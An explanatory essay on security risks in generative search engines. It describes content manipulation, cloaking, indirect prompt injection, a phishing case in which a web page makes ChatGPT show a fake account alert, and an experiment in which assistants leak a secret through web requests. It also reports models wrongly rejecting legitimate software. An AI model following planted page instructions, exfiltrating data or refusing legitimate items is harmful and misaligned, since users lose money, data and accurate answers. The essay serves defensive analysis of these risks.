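# The security of generative AI in search engines and the case for minimum security thresholds

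## What is generative search, and what has to be protected?

Generative search is web search in which a language model writes the answer. The system finds pages relevant to the user's query, and the model uses them to write a few sentences or paragraphs, with links to some of the pages. *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, includes two kinds of product in this category: chatbots that search the web, such as ChatGPT, and summaries on the results pages of ordinary search engines, such as Google's AI Overviews. A provider is the company that offers such a product to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model or index of pages.

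Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can supply some of the material the model uses to write its answers. Outsiders can exploit this, which raises the question of whether providers should have to meet a minimum security threshold, a stated level of protection that a product must reach before release and maintain while in service.

### From a query to an answer

When a user types "which travel insurance covers skiing in Austria", many products first rewrite the query into one or more search strings. A chatbot also uses the earlier conversation when rewriting, so a follow-up such as "and snowboarding?" becomes a complete search.

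In the next step, retrieval, the system selects the pages or passages that the model will read. It may take them from an index, which holds copies from a crawler's last visit, or fetch them live and get whatever the site's server sends at that moment. The system splits long pages into passages and keeps those that best match the query. The model then receives the passages with the query and the provider's standing instructions, and writes the answer. Finally, the product adds citations and displays the result.

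Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven commercial products and divided what the user sees into three parts: the answer itself; references, which are links attached to a particular paragraph or item; and sources, the full list of pages the system accessed, which is usually hidden until the user clicks. Microsoft's Copilot showed no source list at the time of the tests, so a page could influence the wording of its answer without the user being able to see that the page had been used.

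Google's AI Overviews add a step at the start, in which Google's systems decide whether to write an overview at all. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works alongside the ordinary ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria. Overviews also use inputs other than web pages. For weather queries, the figures appear to come from structured data feeds, while the citations point to weather sites.

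Luo and colleagues reduce the whole process to one line:

$$M(Q \,\|\, S(Q)) = R$$

Here *Q* is the query, *S(Q)* is what the search step returns for it, the double bar means that the system joins the two into one text, *M* is the model and *R* is the response. An attacker who publishes suitable material changes *S(Q)* to *S′(Q)*, and the response becomes

$$M(Q \,\|\, S'(Q)) = R'$$

The attacker needs little money and does not touch the model, the query or the provider's servers. Luo and colleagues assume someone who can buy a few cheap domains, build websites, post on social media, edit Wikipedia (where other editors would probably revert the change) and use search engine optimisation to make pages rank high for chosen keywords.

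The second equation makes success look more certain than it is. The search system must first retrieve the planted page, and the model must then use it as the attacker intends. If the system retrieves the page for 20% of the relevant queries, and the model uses it as intended in half of those cases, the attack works 10% of the time. An experiment that gives the planted page directly to the model measures only the second step, so it will overstate how often the same attack would succeed on the open web. The formula also leaves out the provider's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any private files the product can open, all of which may sit in the same input as the attacker's text.

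### Why this differs from a list of links

Ofcom's *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025) defines traditional search by its output, a ranked list of links that users can visit. A fraudulent insurer in that list is one item among several, under its own name and web address, and the user may well distrust it. Generative search can put the insurer's claims in the same paragraph as a consumer association's, in the same tone and under the search provider's brand. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) calls this change a move from navigation to synthesis.

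Few readers follow citations back to the origin of a claim, so citations make up for less of the loss than they should. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis in which US users clicked a traditional result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They also report from an earlier experiment of their own that links raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented. For a reader who does not click, then, a citation mainly makes the answer seem reliable, and an attacker's page can be cited like any other.

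Deceptive pages have always troubled search engines, but generative search adds a new kind of risk. A conventional engine ranks the text of a page and cannot follow instructions in it. A language model receives the provider's instructions, the user's query and the retrieved passages as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to read. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, but current language models offer no equivalent guarantee. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in a page or file so that the model treats it as an instruction.

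### Errors, manipulated answers and breaches

A search engine's AI can give a false answer even when no one has attacked it. In 2024, an AI Overview advised people to eat rocks. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of such mistakes, attributes this one to trouble with nonsensical queries and satire.

The same sentence could have come from content manipulation, which means publishing false or slanted material, with no instructions to the model, so that the model repeats or recommends it. The result looks the same on screen as an honest error, but the two need different remedies. Honest errors occur where the model and the sources are weak, and a provider can measure their rate on a sample of ordinary queries. An attacker picks queries where a false answer benefits them, retries after failures and keeps whatever works, so a low average error rate gives little assurance about the queries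 under attack.

Manipulation also overlaps with ordinary marketing. Generative engine optimisation means writing or arranging web content so that generative search cites or favours it. An insurer can do this honestly by setting out its ski cover in a clear table, or deceptively by inventing a comparison site that ranks it first. A defence has to distinguish between the two, even though the pages may look much the same.

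An attacker can also breach the user's data through exfiltration, which means getting private data out of the system, for instance inside the address of a link that the product opens. Checking the accuracy of answers would not detect this, because the answer may be entirely correct.

### What a product can reach

Four things need protection. Most discussions put the integrity of answers first because every user depends on it. The second is the user's money and data, which can be at risk whether or not the answer is bad. The third is the user's accounts, such as mail, shopping or banking, which are at risk wherever the product can act inside them. The fourth is the availability of the service. An attacker can damage it by making the product fail or refuse to answer on a topic, and the provider damages it too if its only remedy is to switch answers off.

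How much of this a hostile page can affect depends on what the product can access. A product that reads only the public web can recommend a sham insurer, but the user still has to act on the advice. People do act on such advice. Luo and colleagues mention a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT Search. Even this kind of product holds some private material. If a user describes an illness in the conversation, for example, that description is in the same input as the retrieved pages.

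If the product can also read the user's data, it might look up the dates of the skiing trip in the user's mail before it searches. This is convenient, but it means that a model that cannot reliably tell data from instructions reads private mail together with strangers' web pages. If the product also fills in the form and buys the policy for the user, a web page whose instructions the model follows can cost the user money before they have made any decision.

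A single brand can cover more than one of these three types (using only the public web, also using the user's own data, and acting for the user). In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, into a single experience and was adding agents and "personal intelligence" to Search. The same search box may therefore belong to different types for different users, depending on which features and permissions are on.

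### How many people see these answers

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the announcement from its May developer conference, gives over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. Pichai's July remarks put AI Mode above 1 billion and the separate Gemini app at 950 million. The app had reached 1 billion users by 28 October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These figures cannot be added together because the groups overlap. They count people who encountered the feature at least once, so they do not measure how many answers people read.

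The best evidence on the spread by country is a study by Aral and colleagues at MIT. They took 11,372 English-language queries from collections of real searches and ran them through Google in autumn 2024 in the seven countries that then had AI Overviews. A year later they ran the same queries in 243 countries. By then 229 countries had the feature, though France, Turkey, China, Cuba and Iran did not. In the United States, the share of queries with an overview rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were the same, the rise reflects Google's choices or technology, not users' habits. For Covid queries, the share rose from 1% to 66%. A provider can evidently increase or reduce its exposure on a topic at will, which is relevant to whether it should be held responsible for the risk.

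Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, got a much lower figure. They ran 55,393 trending searches from a single US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and saw an overview in 13.7% of them. Differences between the query sets explain most of the gap. Half of the trending searches were about sport, often just a pair of team names, whereas the MIT sample drew heavily on collections of questions. When Xu and colleagues' searches were phrased as questions, 64.7% produced an overview. The figures for political searches are harder to reconcile. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 7.5% of them, while the ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, reported overviews for nearly half of the political and news searches it examined. Because results vary this much, no single percentage describes how often people see overviews.

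The median overview in the audit cited eight sources. On average, 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so a provider that protects only its top-ranked results leaves some of the sources the model uses unprotected. More than half of the cited hostnames appeared only once in forty days, so replacing them with a short list of vetted sites would reduce what the product can answer. About one citation in seven pointed to a platform such as YouTube, Facebook or Reddit, where anyone can open an account and post.

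Researchers disagree about whether these sources are better or worse than ordinary search results. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited more low-credibility sites than traditional search did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with cited domains averaging 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 and first-page results averaging 0.61. Much of that difference came from the lower-ranked results on the page, and the cited domains scored slightly lower than the top three results alone.

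Xu and colleagues then split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked proper support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. The 11.0% figure is an upper limit because the researchers could not read social media posts. If those posts had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%.

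However, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. The start-up Oumi got a similar result with a different method. On 1,609 factual test questions, it judged 91% of overviews correct, but only 39% both correct and fully supported. Google called that test flawed and unlike real searches, according to the technology site TechSpot, which also notes that Google sometimes gives different overviews for the same query seconds apart. Testers therefore have to run each query more than once.

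None of these numbers measures security. If a planted page says that a sham insurer covers skiing, and the overview repeats it with a link, the audit would count the claim as well supported. Measuring security requires the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. The conditions matter because a defence that stops every attack in an old collection may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

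A product could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing to read anything, so that rate has to be reported with the false positive rate, the share of harmless pages or answers that a defence wrongly blocks or flags. With eight sources per overview, a filter that wrongly rejected one harmless page in a hundred would remove a legitimate source from roughly one overview in thirteen.

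## How can a web page change the answer?

Content manipulation works only if the search step returns the planted page and the model then relies on it. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Search spam aims to meet the first, while generative engine optimisation, as researchers first proposed it, aims to meet the second by rearranging a page that the search step already returns.

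### Which publishers get cited

How hard it is to get a false page into an answer depends on whose pages the product tends to use. An outsider needs only an account if the product cites forums, but if it cites only universities and government departments, the outsider has to break into one or deceive its staff. Mochizuki and Noguchi call this difficulty the content-injection barrier. They rate it low for platforms where anyone can post and for sites that people run themselves, medium for news media and companies, and high for academic and government sites.

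They applied the scale to politics, using 33 questions about the policy positions of five parties in the United States and eight in Japan. In May 2026 they put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search on, and collected 3,861 answers. GPT-5 took 67.2% of its US citations and 83.1% of its Japanese ones from the official site of the party in question, and at most 0.1% from low-barrier sources. Gemini took 12.9% of its US citations and 17.2% of its Japanese ones from low-barrier sources. Someone with a cheap domain or a free account therefore had almost no opportunity to get content into GPT-5's answers on these questions, but a fairly good one with Gemini. In Japan, however, low-barrier sources accounted for only 9.8% of the text of Gemini's answers, less than their share of citations.

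The researchers also gave the models three invented user profiles with different politics and levels of knowledge. The mix of sources hardly changed, so an attacker has little need to know who is asking.

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. In the United States, the Republican Party's own site made up 0.9% of Claude's and Gemini's citations about the party, while the opposition parties' sites made up around 20%. But the opposition group consists of four parties, three of them very small, so party size may explain the difference as much as being in office does. Also, 78.9% of Claude's citations about the Republicans went to medium-barrier sources, mostly places where an outsider cannot freely publish. The experiment measured how many of the sources an attacker could have written. It included no attacks, and a model might have ignored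 a false claim in any of those sources.

### What makes the model rely on a page

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested the generation condition separately. They wrote 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, each inviting the model to recommend a product or service. For each question, their software, SearchGEO, replaced either the first or the first three real Google results with planted pages promoting a particular brand. The model could then search again or answer. They ran each of 13 models 308 times, 44 with clean results and 264 with planted ones. Another language model judged whether the answer recommended the attacker's brand.

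The planted material took several forms. The table gives the attack success rate for those that contained no instruction.

| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| A search-result summary making the claim, above a page that does not make it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| False facts in hidden text on a harmless-looking page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
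| Three pages of different kinds that agree with each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A page posing as an institution, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The crude tricks did worst, while the attacks that worked used ordinary visible pages that together looked like good evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the agreeing pages rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted pages in the results. An attacker therefore gains more from several sites that seem unrelated than from one site at the top of the list. The retrieved text may not reveal that one person wrote all of it, so the pages can look like independent sources that agree, which is normally a good reason to accept a claim.

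Copying the design of a real website is less effective at deceiving a model than a human visitor, because the model usually receives only the extracted text. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite the Doppelganger operation, which used more than 700 fake news sites that imitated real media. To deceive a model that receives only text, such a site has to rely on its title, web address and claimed credentials, as the fake institutions in SearchGEO did.

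The choice of model mattered more than the subject of the question. Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates include hidden commands, which nearly always failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's true rate could still be about 1%, since it faced only 264 attempts. Every model faced the same prepared pages, so the test did not include adaptive attacks.

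The two most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude often described the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini seldom searched again and seems to have relied on its training. That would explain why it did so badly in a smaller test where training could not help. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and planted three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented add-on all ten times and supplied the command to install it. Claude never accepted it, but with clean search results it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons in eight of ten cases. A product that behaved this way would have a low attack success rate but a high false positive rate.

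Attacks that the judge counted as failures sometimes still changed the answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it had moved towards the attacker's goal. In 15.0% of the failed attempts with the institution, review and forum post, the answer moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run. The product did not recommend the brand, but it might now describe it favourably or list it as an option.

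### Getting into the results

SearchGEO put its pages directly into the search results. On the open web, such pages would first have to reach the results, traditionally through search spam. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, found that generative search stops nearly all traditional spam.

They collected 1,000 real spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 for some query, 200 for each of five techniques:

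- keyword stuffing, which packs a page with popular search terms;
- link farms, networks of sites that link to each other to look important;
- redirection, which exploits a flaw in a reputable site to forward its visitors elsewhere;
- cloaking, which shows search crawlers one page and people another;
- semantic confusion, which hides an illicit advertisement in copied legitimate text.

The researchers then submitted each query three times to nine products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In 99.78% of cases, the answer did not cite the spam page. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 1,570 failed because the product did not search the web. In almost all the others, the search did not retrieve the spam page. About 150 spam pages reached the model, which cited about 22 of them.

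No keyword-stuffed page succeeded. Semantic confusion worked most often, in 0.42% of attempts, followed by cloaking at 0.16%. Some products were more vulnerable than these averages, such as Komo, a small AI search service, where roughly 4.5% of semantic confusion attempts succeeded.

Query rewriting accounts for part of this resistance. Spammers tune a page to an exact string of keywords, but the product searches for something slightly different. When the researchers sent the rewritten queries to Google itself, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam page. Some of the protection was accidental, because ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, in most cases after misreading the bare keywords as a statement.

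The 99.78% figure is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers chose each page because it appeared in Google's top 50 for one query, so a product that reads only ten results, or uses a different index, would miss many of these pages even with no defence. The spammers were also targeting Google, so the test shows that old spam transfers poorly to generative search, but not how well someone would do by targeting generative search from the start. The test also used old models, mainly GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

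In a second experiment, Chen, Hong and colleagues tried to influence generative search themselves. They built 450 websites for invented brands of the same type of product, in nine groups of 50, and asked generative search engines to recommend a product of that type. Seven groups each used a new technique, and two stood out. One halved the average paragraph length, and the other added likely rewrites of the user's query to the page. On Perplexity, the sites with short paragraphs made up 28.1% of the test sites retrieved, those with predicted queries 19.8%, and the unedited sites 7.3%. Because the test sites competed only with each other, these shares can be used to compare the edits but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed on the open web.

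*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) also found that matching the query's words helps a passage rank higher. In its experiments, inserting the query once at the start of a passage ranked fifth often moved it to first place.

An attacker can avoid most of the competition by targeting a data void, a query for which little reliable material exists. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) explains that planted content faces less competition when authoritative content is scarcer. A new product, a small firm's telephone number or a made-up technical term may have no good page at all. Preferring reputable sites then gives little protection, because the search step has no reputable page to rank above the planted one.

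### Showing crawlers a different page

A request for a web page includes a label, the user agent, that identifies the kind of visitor. The server can also see the visitor's network address. Cloaking uses such details to choose which version of the page to send. In the older form, a search engine's crawler gets a keyword-rich article and a person gets an advertisement. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes the reverse, in which people get a harmless page and AI agents get the attacker's material. Anyone who checks the page in a browser after a complaint will find nothing wrong.

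An attacker can deceive a chatbot without recognising its crawler. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) tested 18 commercial chatbots by asking them about 20 purpose-built websites that sent different marker text to different crawlers. The chatbots often repeated text that the sites had sent only to search engines' crawlers. A page that deceives one search engine can therefore reach chatbots that draw on its index. Many chatbots also visited the sites under the user agent of an ordinary browser, which makes them harder for a cloaking site to identify by user agent but also harder for honest site owners to block.

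In the same experiment, chatbots could still return content from a site after its owner had blocked them or taken the site offline, if a search engine had already indexed it. A false claim may therefore keep circulating after the planted page is deleted, until the stored copies expire.

### A false claims number from start to finish

Suppose a skier breaks a leg in Austria and asks a chatbot for a small insurer's emergency claims number. The insurer prints the number on its policy cards, but no page of its website gives it in plain text, so the query is a data void.

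An attacker has published a false phone number on three low-traffic sites, perhaps a business directory, a travel blog and a forum. The attacker only needs the search system to find them. The chatbot turns the skier's message into a short search containing the insurer's name, the country and words such as "claims" and "phone". The three pages match those words better than the insurer's home page does.

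Assume that the search step returns each planted page 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then returns none of them in 34.3% of searches, exactly one in 44.1%, two in 18.9% and all three in 2.7%. With the success rates that Chen, Ren and colleagues measured on Gemini 3 Flash for one, two and three agreeing sources, the attack works in about 30% of searches:

$$0.441 \times 0.39 + 0.189 \times 0.55 + 0.027 \times 0.77 \approx 0.30$$

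A single page would have succeeded in about 12% of searches (0.30 × 0.39). On GPT-5.4-mini, three agreeing pages succeeded 2.3% of the time. If fewer pages do no better than three, the attack would work on that model in at most 1.5% of searches. Out of every thousand people who ask, the same three pages would send at most 15 to the attacker through GPT-5.4-mini, compared with about 300 through the other model.

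These inputs are rough. The 30% is an assumption, and a search engine that returns one of the pages is probably more likely to return the others. The success rates come from product recommendations, where the model may have information about competing brands. It is unlikely to have a small insurer's claims number, which could make the attack easier. The attack could be harder if the search also returned a page with the genuine number.

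When the attack works, the chatbot presents the number as a fact, perhaps with a citation. The skier might notice a misspelt web address, but a telephone number contains no name to check. The skier calls, and the person who answers asks for a policy number, a date of birth and card details. The call takes place outside the search product, so the provider may never learn of it. If the insurer discovers the fraud and gets the directory page deleted, stored copies may remain, and the other two sites still list the same number.

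### The early experiments on product recommendations

Three research groups showed in 2024 that sellers could influence a model's recommendations by editing their own pages. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama-2, a model whose weights are public, a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended a machine priced at $199. An algorithm then adjusted a string of characters in that machine's description, step by step, to make its name the most likely start of the model's list. After 100 steps, the machine came first. The string was mostly gibberish, and its effect depended on the order of the catalogue. When the researchers shuffled the catalogue in 200 runs, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of them. Optimising the string over many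 different orders raised that share.

This method needs the model's internal calculations, which commercial providers do not share. *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (2026) presents a later method that does not need them. It changes only the retrieved text, for example by adding material written like a review, and its developers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

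In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) first tested what determines a product's rank in an answer when nobody is attacking. They collected 1,147 product pages from manufacturers and used eight products in each of 50 categories. They then rewrote each page to describe each of the rival products in turn, which let them separate the effects of the brand name, the page's text and the page's position in the model's input. Which of the three mattered most varied considerably between models, so a page tuned for one model may do little on another. Their own attack relied on inserted instructions and also worked on Perplexity's live service.

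Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested commercial search products by putting 50 pages about invented products on their own domain. Bing Copilot recommended their fictitious cameras in 34.0% of cases before the attack and 59.4% after it, slightly above the 57.9% for cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Most of their attacks used hidden instructions, so these figures are weak evidence about content manipulation. They also found that addressing the model by name and praising the product sometimes worked without any instruction.

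In their test with four competing products, each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But as more sellers attacked, the search engine recommended all of their products less often than if none had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which they accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off, and it gives honest sellers a reason to start manipulating too.

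### Where honest optimisation ends

Search marketers call permitted methods "white-hat" and forbidden ones "black-hat". *C-SEO Bench* (2025), a set of tests for optimisation aimed at conversational search, defines white-hat methods as those that improve the content to make it more relevant to the model, and black-hat methods as adversarial. A plain table of an insurer's ski cover is clearly white-hat, while keyword stuffing and link farms, which Google's spam policy has long prohibited, are black-hat.

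A list of forbidden techniques does not settle the harder cases, because the same edit can serve either purpose. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that short paragraphs were the most effective technique on several of the products they tested, yet any editor might recommend them. Nestaas and colleagues note that a model tends to favour a page that closely echoes the user's request, and that traditional search advice encourages website owners to match the words people search for. A shop that describes its phones as the best and cheapest because customers type those words has followed that advice, whether or not the claim is true.

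Judging pages by whether they are true would deal with the shop's case, but the search product would then have to verify every promotional claim in every advertisement it reads. There is no agreed way to decide whether many of these claims, such as being the "best", are true.

A more workable boundary is whether the publisher has misrepresented the evidence. An insurer that ranks its own ski policy first, under its own name, is biased, but a reader or a model can discount the source. If the insurer publishes the same ranking on three sites that pose as a consumer group, a newspaper and a forum user, it deceives readers about how many people hold that opinion, even if every sentence is accurate. Inventing credentials also crosses this boundary, as does cloaking, in which the publisher conceals what it has told the machine.

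This boundary is hard to apply in practice. Evidence of false independence comes from who registered the sites, when they appeared and how they cite each other, but the passages the model reads contain little of this. A filter that uses only the text has to judge by style, so it will tend to reject the honest insurer's well-organised table along with the fake consumer group's.

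## How can a web page give the model instructions?

An attacker can also write text addressed to the model, such as a request to end every summary of the page with a particular link. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works even when the user types nothing unusual.

Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described this attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had recently added to its search engine. They used a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. To avoid contaminating real search results, they kept the test pages on their own computers. They wrote the instructions into HTML comments, which browsers do not display. In one scenario, the instructions told the chatbot to persuade the user to reveal their real name and then pass it to the attacker. The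 user only had to chat while the page was open. The attack required no access to Microsoft's servers or the user's account, and neither did the attacks that researchers reported on ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026.

### Why a model follows text in a page

The model receives everything as one continuous text, so providers add labels to show where their own instructions end and where the user's message or a retrieved page begins. But these labels are just more tokens, the word fragments into which software divides text. A spreadsheet never calculates a cell formatted as text, but nothing in the model forces it to treat the words after a particular label only as material to read. The model has only learned in training which responses are likely to be right after each label.

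A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be less useful, because a user who asks for help with an installation guide wants the model to act on the steps in it. Developers therefore try to teach models which instructions should take priority. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach for the resistance of OpenAI's models to planted instructions. OpenAI's training examples include cases where text returned by a tool conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, so the model learns to put the provider and the user first. This makes the model less likely to follow planted text, but an attacker can keep looking for wording that the examples did not cover.

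### Where the text can hide

An attacker usually wants the model to read text that human visitors will not notice. A simple method is to put white letters on a white background, as Rall and colleagues did in their experiment. Comments in the page's code, and metadata such as image descriptions, are also invisible to most visitors. Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the product extracts text from the page. A product that keeps only visible text will drop the comments, but it may keep the white letters unless it also checks their colour.

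Attackers can hide instructions in pictures too. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, describes a study in which the technology company Cisco altered images of text until they looked like noise. Software that scans pictures for text could not read the words, but a model that accepts images still could.

An attacker often doesn't need to hide the text. A user who asks for a summary has usually decided not to read the whole page, so a visible paragraph near the bottom may be enough. Disguising the instructions can also make the attack less effective. Rall and colleagues tested each instruction in plain form and in eleven altered versions, including a Hindi translation, emoji and several kinds of encoding. The plain form worked best, succeeding in just over 12% of attempts across all models. Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters and digits, mostly failed, and no model decoded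 instructions written in binary. However, the researchers tested without a filter, and an attacker who has to get past one may accept a lower success rate to reduce the risk of detection.

A link can also contain instructions. Many search sites accept a query inside a web address, so clicking the link opens the results for that query. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how ChatGPT's website put the text from such a link in the chat box and submitted it without asking the user to confirm. The model then receives the attacker's text as if the user had typed it, and would follow it even if it ignored every instruction in retrieved pages. Better training against indirect prompt injection would not solve this problem, so the provider has to change how its website handles links.

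### What has to go right for the attacker

For an instruction in a web page to work, the product must retrieve the page, or the user must open it and ask about it. The instruction must still be there after the product extracts the page's text and selects passages from it. The model must then follow the instruction, and the product must be able to do what the attacker wants. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to receive it. To steal a password by phishing, the attacker needs the user to click a link and type the password into a fake page.

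Each of these steps can fail. In the SearchGEO tests, hidden commands almost never worked. But an attacker can open an account with the same product, try many wordings in private and publish only the one that works best. What a successful attacker gains depends on what the product can access.

### A changed answer: ChatGPhish

A product that can read only public pages can still display a harmful answer. *ChatGPhish*, a 29 May 2026 report by the security company Permiso, describes how a web page could make ChatGPT show its user a fake security alert.

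The researchers added a few lines of text to a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They presented the text as a required format for any summary of the page, with the normal summary first and an account notice after it. This fits the user's request, because someone who asks for a summary has not specified its format. A blunt order to ignore the user would have been easier for a model to recognise as an attack.

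The user opened the page in Firefox and chose the option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT produced a genuine summary, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to the attacker's site. The model wrote the link in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and ChatGPT's website made it clickable. Nothing on the screen indicated that the link came from the page. Permiso repeated the attack with a page on its own server, which showed that the attack did not depend on GitHub. The company says Firefox was not at fault, since the browser only passed the page to ChatGPT.

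In a second version, the notice contained a QR code. Scanning it with a phone takes the victim away from any link-checking protection on the desktop computer. A third version loaded an image from an address the attacker controlled. The user did not have to click anything, because ChatGPT's website fetched the image as soon as it displayed the answer. The request gave the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time of the summary.

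The image in the third version gives an attacker who runs the website little new information, because their server already receives most of these details when the user opens the page. It reveals more on a site like GitHub, which the attacker does not run. In both cases, it also shows that the visitor used ChatGPT to read the page. Permiso did not show that the text of a conversation could leak in the same way. The fake alert is more dangerous, because the user sees it where they expect OpenAI's own messages.

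Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The next day, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published its findings three weeks later. Neither Permiso nor The Hacker News reported a fix. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem, but does not show whether it planned to change anything.

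### Private data: an experiment with 28 models

The risk increases when the product can also read the user's files. Rall and colleagues built an assistant that could search a fictional company's internal database and fetch web pages. The database contained a secret about the budget of an invented project.

They then asked the assistant to summarise a blog post, which contained part of a Wikipedia article and, in white text on a white background, the attacker's instructions. The instructions were to find the secret, add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and open that address. The assistant did so with the same tool it used to read the web, and the server logged the address, including the secret.

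The researchers tried 89 instruction templates in 12 versions each, which gave 1,068 attempts per model. The table shows the attack success rate for some of the 28 models.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
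| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |

More than half of the models stayed below 2%, and six never sent the secret. Size did not explain the differences. Grok 4's rate was also far above the 4.5% recorded for Grok 3 mini, from the same company. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a product today. The size of the gap still matters, because it shows that two assistants with identical tools can range from almost complete failure to no recorded failure, depending on which model the provider uses.

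A low rate in this test may mean that the model recognised the attack, or that it was unable to complete several steps in the right order. The researchers counted only whether the secret arrived, so the results do not show which happened. If a small model failed to carry out the attack because it was not capable enough, a more capable successor could be more vulnerable.

The averages also understate what a careful attacker could do, because they include many instructions that hardly ever worked. An attacker would choose the best one for the target product. Each of the 20 most effective templates succeeded in 5% to 15% of all its attempts. In plain form, the best of them worked on almost one model in three, and several of these had been public since 2023. Rall and colleagues also tried each version only once per model. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that failed once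 might succeed later. Even a score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.28%, if the attempts were independent.

Other parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers sent the assistant straight to the malicious page, so they did not test whether a search would have found it. They also added no protection beyond what the models had learned in training. The rates therefore apply to an assistant with no added protection that has already opened the malicious page.

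### Why three ordinary features are dangerous together

The assistant in this experiment had access to private data, read text that a stranger could write, and could send information outside the system. This kind of theft requires all three. Without private data, the attacker has nothing to steal. Without the stranger's text, the attacker can't give the assistant instructions. If nothing can leave the system, the model may still follow the instructions and find the secret, but the attacker never receives it.

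Each feature looks harmless on its own. An employee wants the assistant to find company files, and it has to read suppliers' websites to compare them. The feature that lets data out is the hardest to recognise, because it need not be labelled as a way to send anything. Opening a web page, loading an image or running a search sends an address or a query to someone else's computer, and that address or query can contain a few words of stolen text. A company that blocks its assistant from sending email may therefore still leave several ways for data to get out.

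A provider can also create the combination by accident. One team may connect the assistant to the user's mail, and another may later allow answers to include images from the web. Together, these changes could let a stranger read the mail, though neither would alone.

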